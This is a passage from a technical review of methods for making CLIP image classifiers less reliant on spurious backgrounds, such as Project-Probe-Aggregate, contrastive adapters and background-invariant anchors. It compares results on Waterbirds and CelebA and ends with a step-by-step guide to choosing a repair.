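**Project.** Let the rows of $Z$ be the text embeddings of the class names. The matrix

$$\Pi=I-Z^{\top}(ZZ^{\top})^{-1}Z$$

removes those directions from an image embedding $u$. A linear classifier $f_b(u)=W_b\,\Pi u$ then learns the classes from what remains. Its loss includes a correction for class sizes, so that it doesn't make errors on waterbirds merely because they are rare.

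With less information about the bird, this classifier should rely more on the background. The paper proves this for linear regression, where the weight on the spurious feature changes from γ to

$$\gamma'=\gamma+\frac{r_s^{\top}r_o}{r_s^{\top}r_s}$$

Here $r_s$ is the part of the spurious feature that the remaining core features can't predict, and $r_o$ is the corresponding part of the removed class information. If water and the removed information about waterbirds tend to occur together in the training data, the weight on water rises.

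The proof assumes that the projection affects only core features. In practice it affects the whole embedding, and the text embedding of "waterbird" probably encodes some information about water, so the projection may also remove some background information. But it removes only two of the 1,024 directions in the ResNet-50's embedding, which should leave plenty of it.

**Probe.** Each training image gets a guessed group $\hat g$, made up of its class and whether $f_b$ classified it correctly. A second linear classifier $h$ learns to predict these groups with the loss

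$$\ell=-\ln\frac{\exp\big(h_{\hat g}(u)+\tau\ln\hat\beta_{\hat g}\big)}{\sum_{g}\exp\big(h_g(u)+\tau\ln\hat\beta_g\big)}$$

where $\hat\beta_g$ is the share of training images in group $g$ and τ is a setting close to 1. The added terms handicap rare groups during training. With the true Waterbirds groups and τ = 1, the score for "waterbird on land" starts 4.1 lower than the score for "landbird on land". The classifier has to learn a higher score to compensate, and keeps that advantage when the handicap disappears at test time.

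**Aggregate.** The weights of all groups in a class are added up to give one set of weights per class:

$$w_y=\sum_{g\in\hat{\mathcal G}(y)}W_g$$

#### What the optimality result assumes

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (PPA) proves that this classifier minimizes the mean error across groups, rather than the error of the worst group. The proof assumes true groups and exact group probabilities, whereas PPA uses guessed groups and estimated probabilities.

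There is a further problem in the last step of the proof. The optimal rule adds up the group probabilities within each class, after dividing each by how common the group is. PPA adds up their logarithms instead, and the two rules can disagree. Suppose all four groups are equally common, and an image has these probabilities:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Landbird | 0.18 | 0.09 |

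The optimal answer is "waterbird", with a total of 0.73, against 0.27 for "landbird". PPA's rule adds the logarithms, which gives −4.9 for waterbirds and −4.1 for landbirds, so it outputs "landbird".

Adding the weights may still help for another reason. If each group's weights are roughly a bird part plus a background part, then each class's sum includes the same two background parts, one for water and one for land. These cancel when the classifier compares the classes, leaving only the bird parts.

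#### Results

With ViT-L/14, PPA reaches a worst-group accuracy of 87.2% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA. An experiment with the ResNet-50 shows what each part contributes:

| Version | Waterbirds worst group (%) | CelebA worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, no correction for group size | 54.4 | 29.4 |
| Correction, no projection | 81.6 | 70.0 |
| Both (PPA) | 84.3 | 91.1 |
| Correction with true groups | 86.8 | 91.5 |

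Correcting for group size accounts for most of the improvement on Waterbirds, while projection adds 21 points on CelebA. The difference between the last two rows on CelebA is too small to support a conclusion. The test set has only 180 blond men, so if they are the worst group, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about two points.

The projected classifier misclassified 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land, about as many as JTT did. These birds made up 44% of its errors, compared with 24% of JTT's and 16% of the zero-shot classifier's.

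PPA's group classifier has 4,096 weights, or 0.016% of the ResNet-50's 25.6 million parameters. The paper's abstract gives the share as less than 0.01%, which is slightly too low for this encoder. Training the whole ResNet-50 instead gave almost the same worst-group accuracy, 83.7% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on CelebA.

### Unnamed features and several at once

PfR can balance only the features that the user names. The chest-drain test was possible because earlier research had identified drains as a shortcut. If a classifier relies on a watermark and the user asks about the background, balancing the guessed groups won't correct that reliance, even if the guesses are accurate.

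PPA doesn't need the name of the spurious feature, but it needs a text encoder that has learned the classes. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* gives X-rays as an example where a general CLIP model may not have learned them. Some errors come from blurred or mislabelled images rather than shortcuts, but these images also end up in the error set, and the second classifier gives them extra weight.

Both methods have more difficulty with several spurious features at once, because each added feature splits the rare groups into smaller ones. In a class of 4,000 training images with two features that each match the class 95% of the time, independently of each other, only about ten images conflict with both. If CLIP predicts each feature correctly 95% of the time, it will place about 36 images in that group, and only about nine of them will belong there.

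PPA guesses two groups per class, however many spurious features there are. It puts all the images that the biased classifier gets wrong in the same group, whether the background, an accompanying object or both are atypical for the class. If the biased classifier relies mainly on the background, images where only the object is atypical will mostly stay in the larger group, and the second classifier can still rely on the object. None of PPA's five benchmarks varies two spurious features independently.

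### Group labels used to choose settings

These methods have settings that must be chosen, such as the weight λ in JTT. Liu and colleagues chose theirs by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires group labels for those images. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Ordinary training with well-chosen settings did better, reaching 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA.

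*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why average validation accuracy can be a poor guide for choosing a model. Validation images usually have the same spurious correlation as the training images, so a model that uses the shortcut scores well on them. Also, when a network begins to unlearn a shortcut, its accuracy on the common groups falls for a while, so stopping at the highest average accuracy may end training just before the model improves.

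Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measure the damage with the "price of unawareness", which is the best worst-group accuracy among all the settings tried, divided by the worst-group accuracy of the setting with the best average accuracy. For JTT on Waterbirds it was 1.36. They also propose a method without such settings, which finds rare groups from how each image's loss changes during training. It raised worst-group accuracy from 44.9% to 55.9% on Waterbirds but only from 34.8% to 40.0% on CelebA, where group DRO with true group labels reached 85.7%.

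All these figures come from retraining whole networks. A linear probe on CLIP has fewer settings and may lose less accuracy when they are chosen without group labels, but the results for probes don't show whether it does. Zhang and Ré used validation group labels to choose settings, and *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (PPA) used them to choose both τ and the best of 100 passes through the data. With τ fixed at 1, PPA's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell only from 84.3% to 82.7%. Setlur and colleagues don't explain how they chose PfR's settings. *ProME* (2026) also uses validation group labels, both to fit its classifier and to choose settings, and reports 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA.

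The researchers tested PPA once without group labels, on photographs of six actions, such as climbing and throwing, in unusual places. The dataset has no validation set, so they used the classifier from the last training pass. With the ResNet-50, PPA scored 76.8% on the worst group, JTT 58.5% and zero-shot CLIP 74.4%. With ViT-L/14, PPA scored 91.5% and JTT 90.2%. All these scores are consistent with a worst group of 82 images, the number of test photographs of throwing. If the worst group is that size, PPA classified only two more photographs correctly than zero-shot CLIP with the ResNet-50, and one more than JTT with ViT-L/14.

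Inferred group labels can also help choose settings. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) chooses them using groups inferred from a trained model. The choice matters because the best and worst settings for its method differ in worst-group accuracy by about 10 points on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and 25 on UrbanCars. With PfR, CLIP could also label the backgrounds of the validation images, but its mistakes would then affect both the training and the choice of settings.

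A small set of hand-labelled images is safer. JTT did as well on Waterbirds with 119 validation images as with the full set, which is ten times as large, but its worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0% when Liu and colleagues halved that number. The Waterbirds validation set has as many waterbirds on land as on water, so 119 images include about 13 waterbirds on land. A random sample with the training set's proportions would include only one or two, too few to measure accuracy on that group. Someone whose images lack background labels could use CLIP's guesses to find likely members of the rare groups and then check those by hand.

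## Fine-tuning with losses that bring groups together

The probes in the previous section train a classifier on CLIP's fixed embeddings. Another family of methods changes the embeddings so that a waterbird in a forest is closer to other waterbirds than to other forest scenes. When the training set contains some images that conflict with the spurious correlation, these methods do about as well as a group-balanced probe and seldom better. They are most useful when the training set has no such images, because reweighting can't help then.

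### Contrastive adapters

Zhang and Ré noticed that CLIP's worst-group accuracy tends to be lower when it places the groups of a class further apart. An ordinary adapter pulls each image towards the text embedding of its class, but on CelebA this doesn't reliably bring the groups closer together. They therefore added a loss that compares images with each other. They keep the encoders frozen and train only the adapter, which for CLIP's ResNet-50 has about 260,000 weights, or 1% as many as the encoder.

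For each class, the method picks three sets of images:

- an anchor $u$, which zero-shot CLIP gets wrong
- $P$ positives $p$ from the same class, which zero-shot CLIP gets right
- negatives $m$, the images from other classes that lie closest to the anchor

If $a(u)$ is the adapter's output rescaled to length one, the loss for the anchor is

$$\ell(u)=-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\log\frac{e^{a(u)\cdot a(p)/\tau}}{e^{a(u)\cdot a(p)/\tau}+\sum_{m}e^{a(u)\cdot a(m)/\tau}}$$

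Suppose the anchor is a waterbird in a forest, with a similarity of 0.5 to a waterbird on a lake and 0.7 to a landbird in a similar forest. With τ = 0.1 and only these two comparisons, the loss is 2.1. If training changes the similarities to 0.8 and 0.3, the loss drops to 0.007.

The adapter also keeps its usual loss, which compares images with the class prompts, but images that the zero-shot model misclassified now appear as often as those it classified correctly. Training requires only class labels, but Zhang and Ré used group labels on the validation images to choose settings.

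An experiment with the ResNet-50 separates the two changes. These are worst-group accuracies in per cent:

| Adapter | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.8 | 36.1 | 70.7 |
| Zero-shot errors repeated | 56.3 | 84.5 | 58.7 |
| Contrastive loss | 75.2 | 51.4 | 67.4 |
| Both | 83.7 | 90.0 | 62.0 |

The contrastive loss matters most on Waterbirds. On CelebA, most of the gain comes from repeating the training examples that the zero-shot classifier got wrong. A plain linear probe trained on data balanced in the same way scored 89.6%, and even averaging an ordinary probe's outputs with the zero-shot predictions gave 85.6%.

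Living-17 has 17 classes of animals, and its groups are narrower types such as gibbons and gorillas within "ape". The groups are about equally common in the training data, so there is little imbalance to correct, and the contrastive adapter does worse than the ordinary one. With ViT-L/14, the contrastive adapter also does worse, scoring 80.0% compared with 82.8% for the ordinary one. Contrastive adapters help with rare groups but do not improve the features in general.

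They can work with very little data. When trained on 100 Waterbirds images, only one of which showed a waterbird on land, the adapter still beat zero-shot classification by 20.8 points on the worst group.

It's unclear how easily others can reproduce the main results. When You and colleagues ran contrastive adapters on the ResNet-50, they got 69.9% on Waterbirds and 64.0% on CelebA, 14 and 26 points below the original figures. The choice of anchors is one weak point, because zero-shot CLIP misclassifies fewer than half of the training set's waterbirds on land.

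### Recalibrating the projection layer

CLIP's image encoder ends with a projection layer, which maps the network's output into the space that images and texts share. You and colleagues train only this layer. They first train it in the ordinary way and collect the images it gets wrong as a calibration set. These images then serve as anchors in a loss like the one above, with one addition. The positives include an estimate $c_y$ of the centre of the class, which each batch updates:

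$$c_y\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,c_y+\gamma\,\bar p$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average output for the positives in the batch, and γ sets how fast the centre moves. Another term, applied to the whole training set, raises the cosine similarity between images of the same class and lowers it between images of different classes. Without that term, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls by 7.3 points for the ResNet-50 and 1.2 for the vision transformer. Using the centre raises this accuracy by 3.9 and 2.6 points, respectively. Choosing the nearest images as negatives takes more computation and works no better than choosing them at random.

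The method needs class labels but doesn't train on group labels. You and colleagues compared it with several others on a CLIP ViT, including on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Group labels for training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 57.9 | 23.3 | 14.1 |
| JTT | No | 83.6 | 75.6 | 51.0 |
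| Contrastive adapter | No | 86.1 | 76.1 | 49.6 |
| You and colleagues' calibration | No | 88.2 | 84.8 | 64.1 |
| Yang and colleagues' loss | Yes | 89.9 | 87.8 | 66.3 |
| DFR | Yes | 89.7 | 85.6 | 68.1 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 90.8 | 88.3 | 67.0 |

The calibration comes within four points of the best result in each column. It also helps on faces and X-rays, so it doesn't merely suppress one kind of background. But the improvement on X-rays comes with a drop in average accuracy from 90.5% to 73.5%, the same as with group DRO. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* lists identical figures for JTT and group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA. Those figures probably come from this comparison, so they aren't independent confirmation of it.

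The ResNet-50 results are weaker. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rises from 45.6% to 76.9%, but average accuracy drops from 94.1% to 77.6%. On CelebA, the calibrated model reaches 73.7% on the worst group, about what Zhang and Ré measured for the same encoder without further training.

### Stating the shortcut in words

Yang and colleagues, who had found that CLIP relies on babies to recognise pacifiers, also train only the projection layers, for both images and text. In preliminary experiments, leaving the rest of the encoders unchanged gave better results than training them as well. Their method continues CLIP's own contrastive training, with class prompts as captions, and adds three terms:

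$$L=L_{\text{CLIP}}+L_{\text{image}}+L_{\text{text}}+L_{\text{spurious}}$$

The image term pulls images of the same class together and pushes images of different classes apart, and the text term does the same for prompts. The spurious term separates prompts that describe different groups, such as a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land. This is meant to stop the class name and the background from sharing an embedding, which is the central fault in Setlur and colleagues' theory. This version requires only the name of the spurious feature. Another version separates images of different groups instead of prompts, and needs a group label for every training image.

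The paper's abstract reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds 23% higher than ordinary training for the ResNet-50 and 32% higher for the ViT-L/14. The full results show where those gains come from. All figures are percentages:

| Training | ResNet-50 worst group | ResNet-50 average | ViT-L/14 worst group | ViT-L/14 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 44.9 | 90.8 | 34.0 | 88.5 |
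| Ordinary | 54.4 | 93.5 | 58.1 | 96.8 |
| CLIP's loss alone | 77.1 | 81.3 | 89.7 | 97.2 |
| All terms, spurious feature in prompts | 77.5 | 84.7 | 89.7 | 97.1 |
| All terms, spurious feature in images | 77.5 | 83.2 | 90.5 | 96.9 |

Fine-tuning with CLIP's original loss provides nearly all of the gain. The added terms contribute 0.4 points on the ResNet-50 and at most 0.8 on the ViT-L/14, both smaller than the sampling error, though they also raise the ResNet-50's average accuracy by two to three points. The abstract describes average accuracy as unchanged from ordinary training. This is true for the ViT-L/14, but the ResNet-50's average falls by about nine points.

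Yang and colleagues rely more on heatmaps, which cover the bird better with the added terms. But their heatmap score is hard to interpret because it can be low even when the model attends to the bird.

Yang and colleagues also tried the method on two ImageNet shortcuts, fine-tuning on two classes each time. For pacifiers and water bottles, worst-group accuracy rose from 30.8% to 96.2%, but ordinary training also reached 96.2%. For can openers and letter openers, the version with prompts lowered worst-group accuracy from 75.0% to 68.0% and average accuracy from 86.4% to 73.9%. They suggest that can openers vary too much in shape for the available photographs to cover, and that their metal parts resemble the cans. If so, the model lacks a good core feature to use instead of the shortcut, and weakening the shortcut leaves it with less information for telling the classes apart.

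### Training on regions of an image

*RAVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) works with regions of an image, because a loss on the whole image doesn't identify which part is misleading. The method is for models fine-tuned on a small captioned dataset, where butterflies, for example, might nearly always appear with flowers.

The search for the shortcut uses a separate set of images with class labels. The method divides each image into regions, embeds them, and clusters similar ones, so that flowers form one cluster and butterflies another. It keeps a cluster only if, in enough of the misclassified images that contain it, the region most similar to the wrong class name belongs to that cluster. It then ranks the remaining clusters by how much accuracy differs between images with and without them. For one class, the score is

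$$G=\frac{2\min(n_{\text{in}},n_{\text{out}})}{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}}\,(p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{out}})$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the accuracy on the $n_{\text{in}}$ images with the cluster and $p_{\text{out}}$ the accuracy on the $n_{\text{out}}$ images without it. The fraction reduces the score when either set is small. The ranking adds up the sizes of these scores over the classes.

A new round of fine-tuning then combines CLIP's loss with two terms for regions. One of them is

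$$L_R=-\log\frac{s(R_i,y_i)}{\sum_j s(R_i,y_j)+P}$$

$R_i$ contains the regions of image $i$ outside the spurious cluster, and $s(R_i,y)$ grows with the similarity between class name $y$ and the region in $R_i$ that matches it best. The penalty $P$ grows when spurious regions resemble the class names they accompany. The model can lower this loss by matching "butterfly" to the butterfly rather than the flower. The other term compares the right regions with regions from other images. Neither term requires group labels, and the method takes class names from the captions.

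#### The 654 fine-tuned models

To test the search, Varma and colleagues built 620 fine-tuning sets in which a visual feature accompanied a class, so that a model could learn the feature as a shortcut. The feature was a red rectangle on a digit or a piece of clothing in the artificial sets, and a real object in COCO photographs in the others. They kept the 654 cases in which the model had clearly learned the shortcut.

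On average, 62% of the ten highest-ranked regions showed the planted feature. The paper describes this as a 191% improvement on the closest competing method, which was a random ordering that scored 21%. Where the models had learned the strongest shortcuts, precision rose to 91%, compared with 42% for the detection method of Yang and colleagues. The test supplied the true boxes around objects, which a user would have to get from a detector.

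The results for repair cover fewer cases. In the 192 cases with real photographs where more than six of the ten regions were right, worst-group accuracy was 31.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, 37.8% after fine-tuning with upsampling and 39.1% with the region loss. In the 106 cases where the search did best, it was 37.7% with upsampling and 40.8% with the region loss. The paper reports this difference of 3.1 percentage points as an "8.2% improvement", which is relative to the upsampling result.

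The range of planted objects makes this a broader test than Waterbirds. Average accuracy also rose, from 64.0% to 69.8% in the larger set of cases, but worst-group accuracy remained low. The models had learned these shortcuts during fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the loss can remove shortcuts that CLIP learned from its web data.

### When no training image conflicts

If every waterbird in the training set is on water, there is no rare group to upweight. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 82.2% to 27.6% when images of birds on mismatched backgrounds are removed from the training set.

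*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports a similar problem with CLIP. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 70.2% with the usual training set but 48.8% without conflicting images, about the same as zero-shot classification. The paper's method trains a separate model and uses CLIP only for guidance about the broader category that both classes share, which here is birds. This method reached 84.4% with the usual training set and 79.7% without conflicting images.

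#### Background-invariant anchors

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* describes a method that changes the whole image encoder before anyone trains a classifier. Since a CLIP embedding is roughly an object part plus a background part, averaging one object's embeddings over many backgrounds should leave mostly the object. The method takes cut-out birds and scenes of 50 kinds and proceeds in two steps:

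1. Paste each bird $x$ onto $K$ random backgrounds $b_k$, embed the composites with the original encoder $f^*$, and average them. Rescaled to length one, the average is the bird's anchor:

$$\bar z=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}f^*(x,b_k),\qquad \mathbf a=\frac{\bar z}{\lVert\bar z\rVert}$$

2. Paste the bird onto new backgrounds and train a copy of the encoder, $f$, to give every composite that same embedding, by minimising $1-\cos(f(x,b),\mathbf a)$.

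The experiments used 10 backgrounds per anchor. Worst-group accuracy was 91.8% with eight backgrounds and still reached 87.1% with one. With only one, the target includes an arbitrary scene, but the new encoder can't predict that scene from other composites, so it learns mainly the bird.

The fair comparison is with an encoder trained on the same kind of composites in the ordinary way, using class labels. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of a linear probe on a ViT-B/16 in per cent:

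| Encoder training | CLIP, usual Waterbirds | CLIP, no conflicting images | SigLIP 2, usual Waterbirds | SigLIP 2, no conflicting images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 24.5 | 67.4 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, on composites | 82.7 | 71.4 | 88.3 | 76.8 |
| Anchors | 92.1 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |

With the usual training set, the anchors add almost nothing, since DFR on features from an ordinarily trained model comes within one point of them. They make a large difference when there are no conflicting images. The probe is never trained on waterbirds on land, but the encoder has already been trained on waterbirds pasted onto rainforests and many other scenes, so the result doesn't show that the method works without such examples.

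The advantage over ordinary training on composites also depends on the checkpoint. With OpenAI's weights and no conflicting images, the scores were 87.4% and 91.1%, and the higher score varied by almost five points between runs.

The cut-outs don't need to be perfect. Replacing the exact outlines with rectangular boxes lowered worst-group accuracy from 91.6% to 82.5%. Using only 50 birds, pasted onto enough backgrounds, came within three points of using the full set.

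#### From composites to photographs

In one experiment, the researchers replaced the anchors with two random vectors, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds but 11.7% and 7.1% on two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal's natural photographs. An encoder can therefore reach 90% on Waterbirds without learning anything about birds that carries over to natural photographs. The researchers attribute the failure to forgetting, but an encoder that had only forgotten the birds should do no worse than guessing, which gives 50% on a choice between two birds. Average accuracy on the two pairs was 23.1% and 14.7%, so the cause remains unclear.

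The real anchors do carry over, raising worst-group accuracy on the same pairs by more than 10 points over the original encoders. In a zero-shot test of SigLIP 2 on bramblings and bulbuls, worst-group accuracy rose from 36.3% to 56.7%. The researchers also trained an encoder on cut-out vehicles other than trucks and motorbikes, then tested it on photographs in which cars and trucks had swapped backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy was 30 points higher than the original CLIP encoder's. Since it had never trained on cut-out trucks, it must have learned to ignore backgrounds for vehicles more generally.

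The method works only for features that one can cut away from the object. For instance, it can't separate hair colour from gender in CelebA.

### Costs outside the task

Most of the results above come from the task each method was trained for. A model can improve on that task while getting worse at others.

#### Forgotten scenes

The background-invariant encoder is an extreme example. Training it on birds reduced its zero-shot accuracy on photographs of oceans from 81% to 1%, on classrooms from 93% to 0% and on castles from 76% to 38%. Accuracy on igloos fell only from 93% to 81%. All of these had served as backgrounds during training, so the encoder had learned to ignore them. This may not matter for a bird classifier, but the encoder would be poorly suited to sorting holiday photographs by location.

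Later fine-tuning can also easily undo the improvement. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole encoder on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, worst-group accuracy dropped sharply, so they recommend leaving the encoder frozen and training only a probe.

#### General accuracy after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning CLIP on other data can also lower its accuracy on Waterbirds. In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with CLIP's own contrastive loss, and accuracy fell on both conflicting groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Yang and colleagues got gains from the same loss, but they trained on Waterbirds itself, changed only the projection layers, and stopped when worst-group validation accuracy was highest.

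Kim and colleagues' remedy uses captions with misleading additions, such as "a photo of a tench in the mountains". A language model supplies the additions after a general question about likely spurious correlations, so nobody has to name the shortcut in a particular dataset. The loss is

$$L=L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde q\,\|\,q)$$

where $\tilde q$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the original and the fine-tuned model assign to such captions, leaving out captions that name the image's true class. The second term grows when fine-tuning changes how the model responds to the additions.

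They report that this raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 14.3 points without training on Waterbirds, while other careful fine-tuning methods lower it. The added term is designed to prevent new shortcuts rather than remove existing ones, so part of the gain probably comes from better animal recognition after training on ImageNet.

The table shows results for ViT-L/14 on ImageNet and on four of its variants:

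| Fine-tuning on ImageNet | ImageNet (%) | Average of four variants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 72.0 |
| Ordinary | 84.7 | 65.2 |
| CLIP's loss | 86.2 | 72.8 |
| StarFT | 86.4 | 76.1 |

These variants use ImageNet's own categories, so they don't measure how fine-tuning affects accuracy on other categories. *CLIP-FMoE* (2026) tested a wider range of categories after fine-tuning a ViT-L/14 on detailed captions. Average zero-shot accuracy fell by almost 4%, most clearly on fine distinctions such as those between aircraft models. The paper's own method, which combines several specialised versions of the network, kept the drop below 1%.

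#### A second shortcut

Reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another. *ExMap* (2024) applied DFR to UrbanCars, where the background and a second object are both misleading. Balancing the data by background made the model rely less on the background, but more on the second object than an ordinarily trained network does. Balancing by the second object reduced reliance on that object but increased reliance on the background.

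In *Peel, Don't Whack*, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 8.3 points of accuracy when only the background conflicted with the car, 10.1 when only the object did, and 61.4 when both did. Three methods that use no group labels (EIIL, SPARE and CSI) still lost between 45 and 59 points when both conflicted. The paper's own method, which used a hand-written list, lost no accuracy. These are not CLIP models, but the same risk applies to any loss that targets only the background.

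### Choosing a repair

The choice depends mostly on which labels are available, whether the training set contains conflicting images, and whether the user can change the encoder. It helps to start with the options that need fewer resources.

1. **Build the test before the repair**, in the same way as for choosing a checkpoint, and include a second suspected feature if there is one. If another checkpoint already does well enough, no repair is necessary.
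2. **If the images have no class labels**, correct the zero-shot predictions, by averaging the prompts over backgrounds if you can name them, or with SegDebias if you can name only the object.
3. **If there are class labels and some conflicting images**, fit a group-balanced probe with true group labels. When labelling every image costs too much, let CLIP guess a feature that you can name, then check the small guessed groups by hand. For an unknown feature, use *Project-Probe-Aggregate*. All of these work on stored embeddings, so they are possible even when the encoder runs on someone else's server. Contrastive adapters do too, but compare them with an ordinary adapter on the same validation images.
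4. **If there are class labels but no conflicting images**, collect some or make them by pasting cut-out objects onto other backgrounds, then return to step 3. Waterbirds consists of such composites, and DFR works well on it. Retraining the encoder with anchors makes sense when you can change its weights and want to use it for several tasks with the same kind of object.
5. **If the shortcut appeared during your own fine-tuning**, go back to the original checkpoint and try a probe on the frozen encoder. If the task requires fine-tuning, for example because users will search with free text, StarFT's added term is a reasonable choice for shortcuts you can't predict. RAVL's region loss is an option when the misleading feature is a visible object.
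6. **If the feature is part of the object or spread over the whole image**, as with gender in a face or traces of the camera, cutting out the object won't remove it. Use a probe from step 3 with groups defined by that feature.
7. **Test the repaired model on natural photographs**, on the second feature, and on any unrelated classes it still has to recognise. If it fails on the unrelated classes, keep the original encoder for those and use the repaired one only for the task it was trained on.
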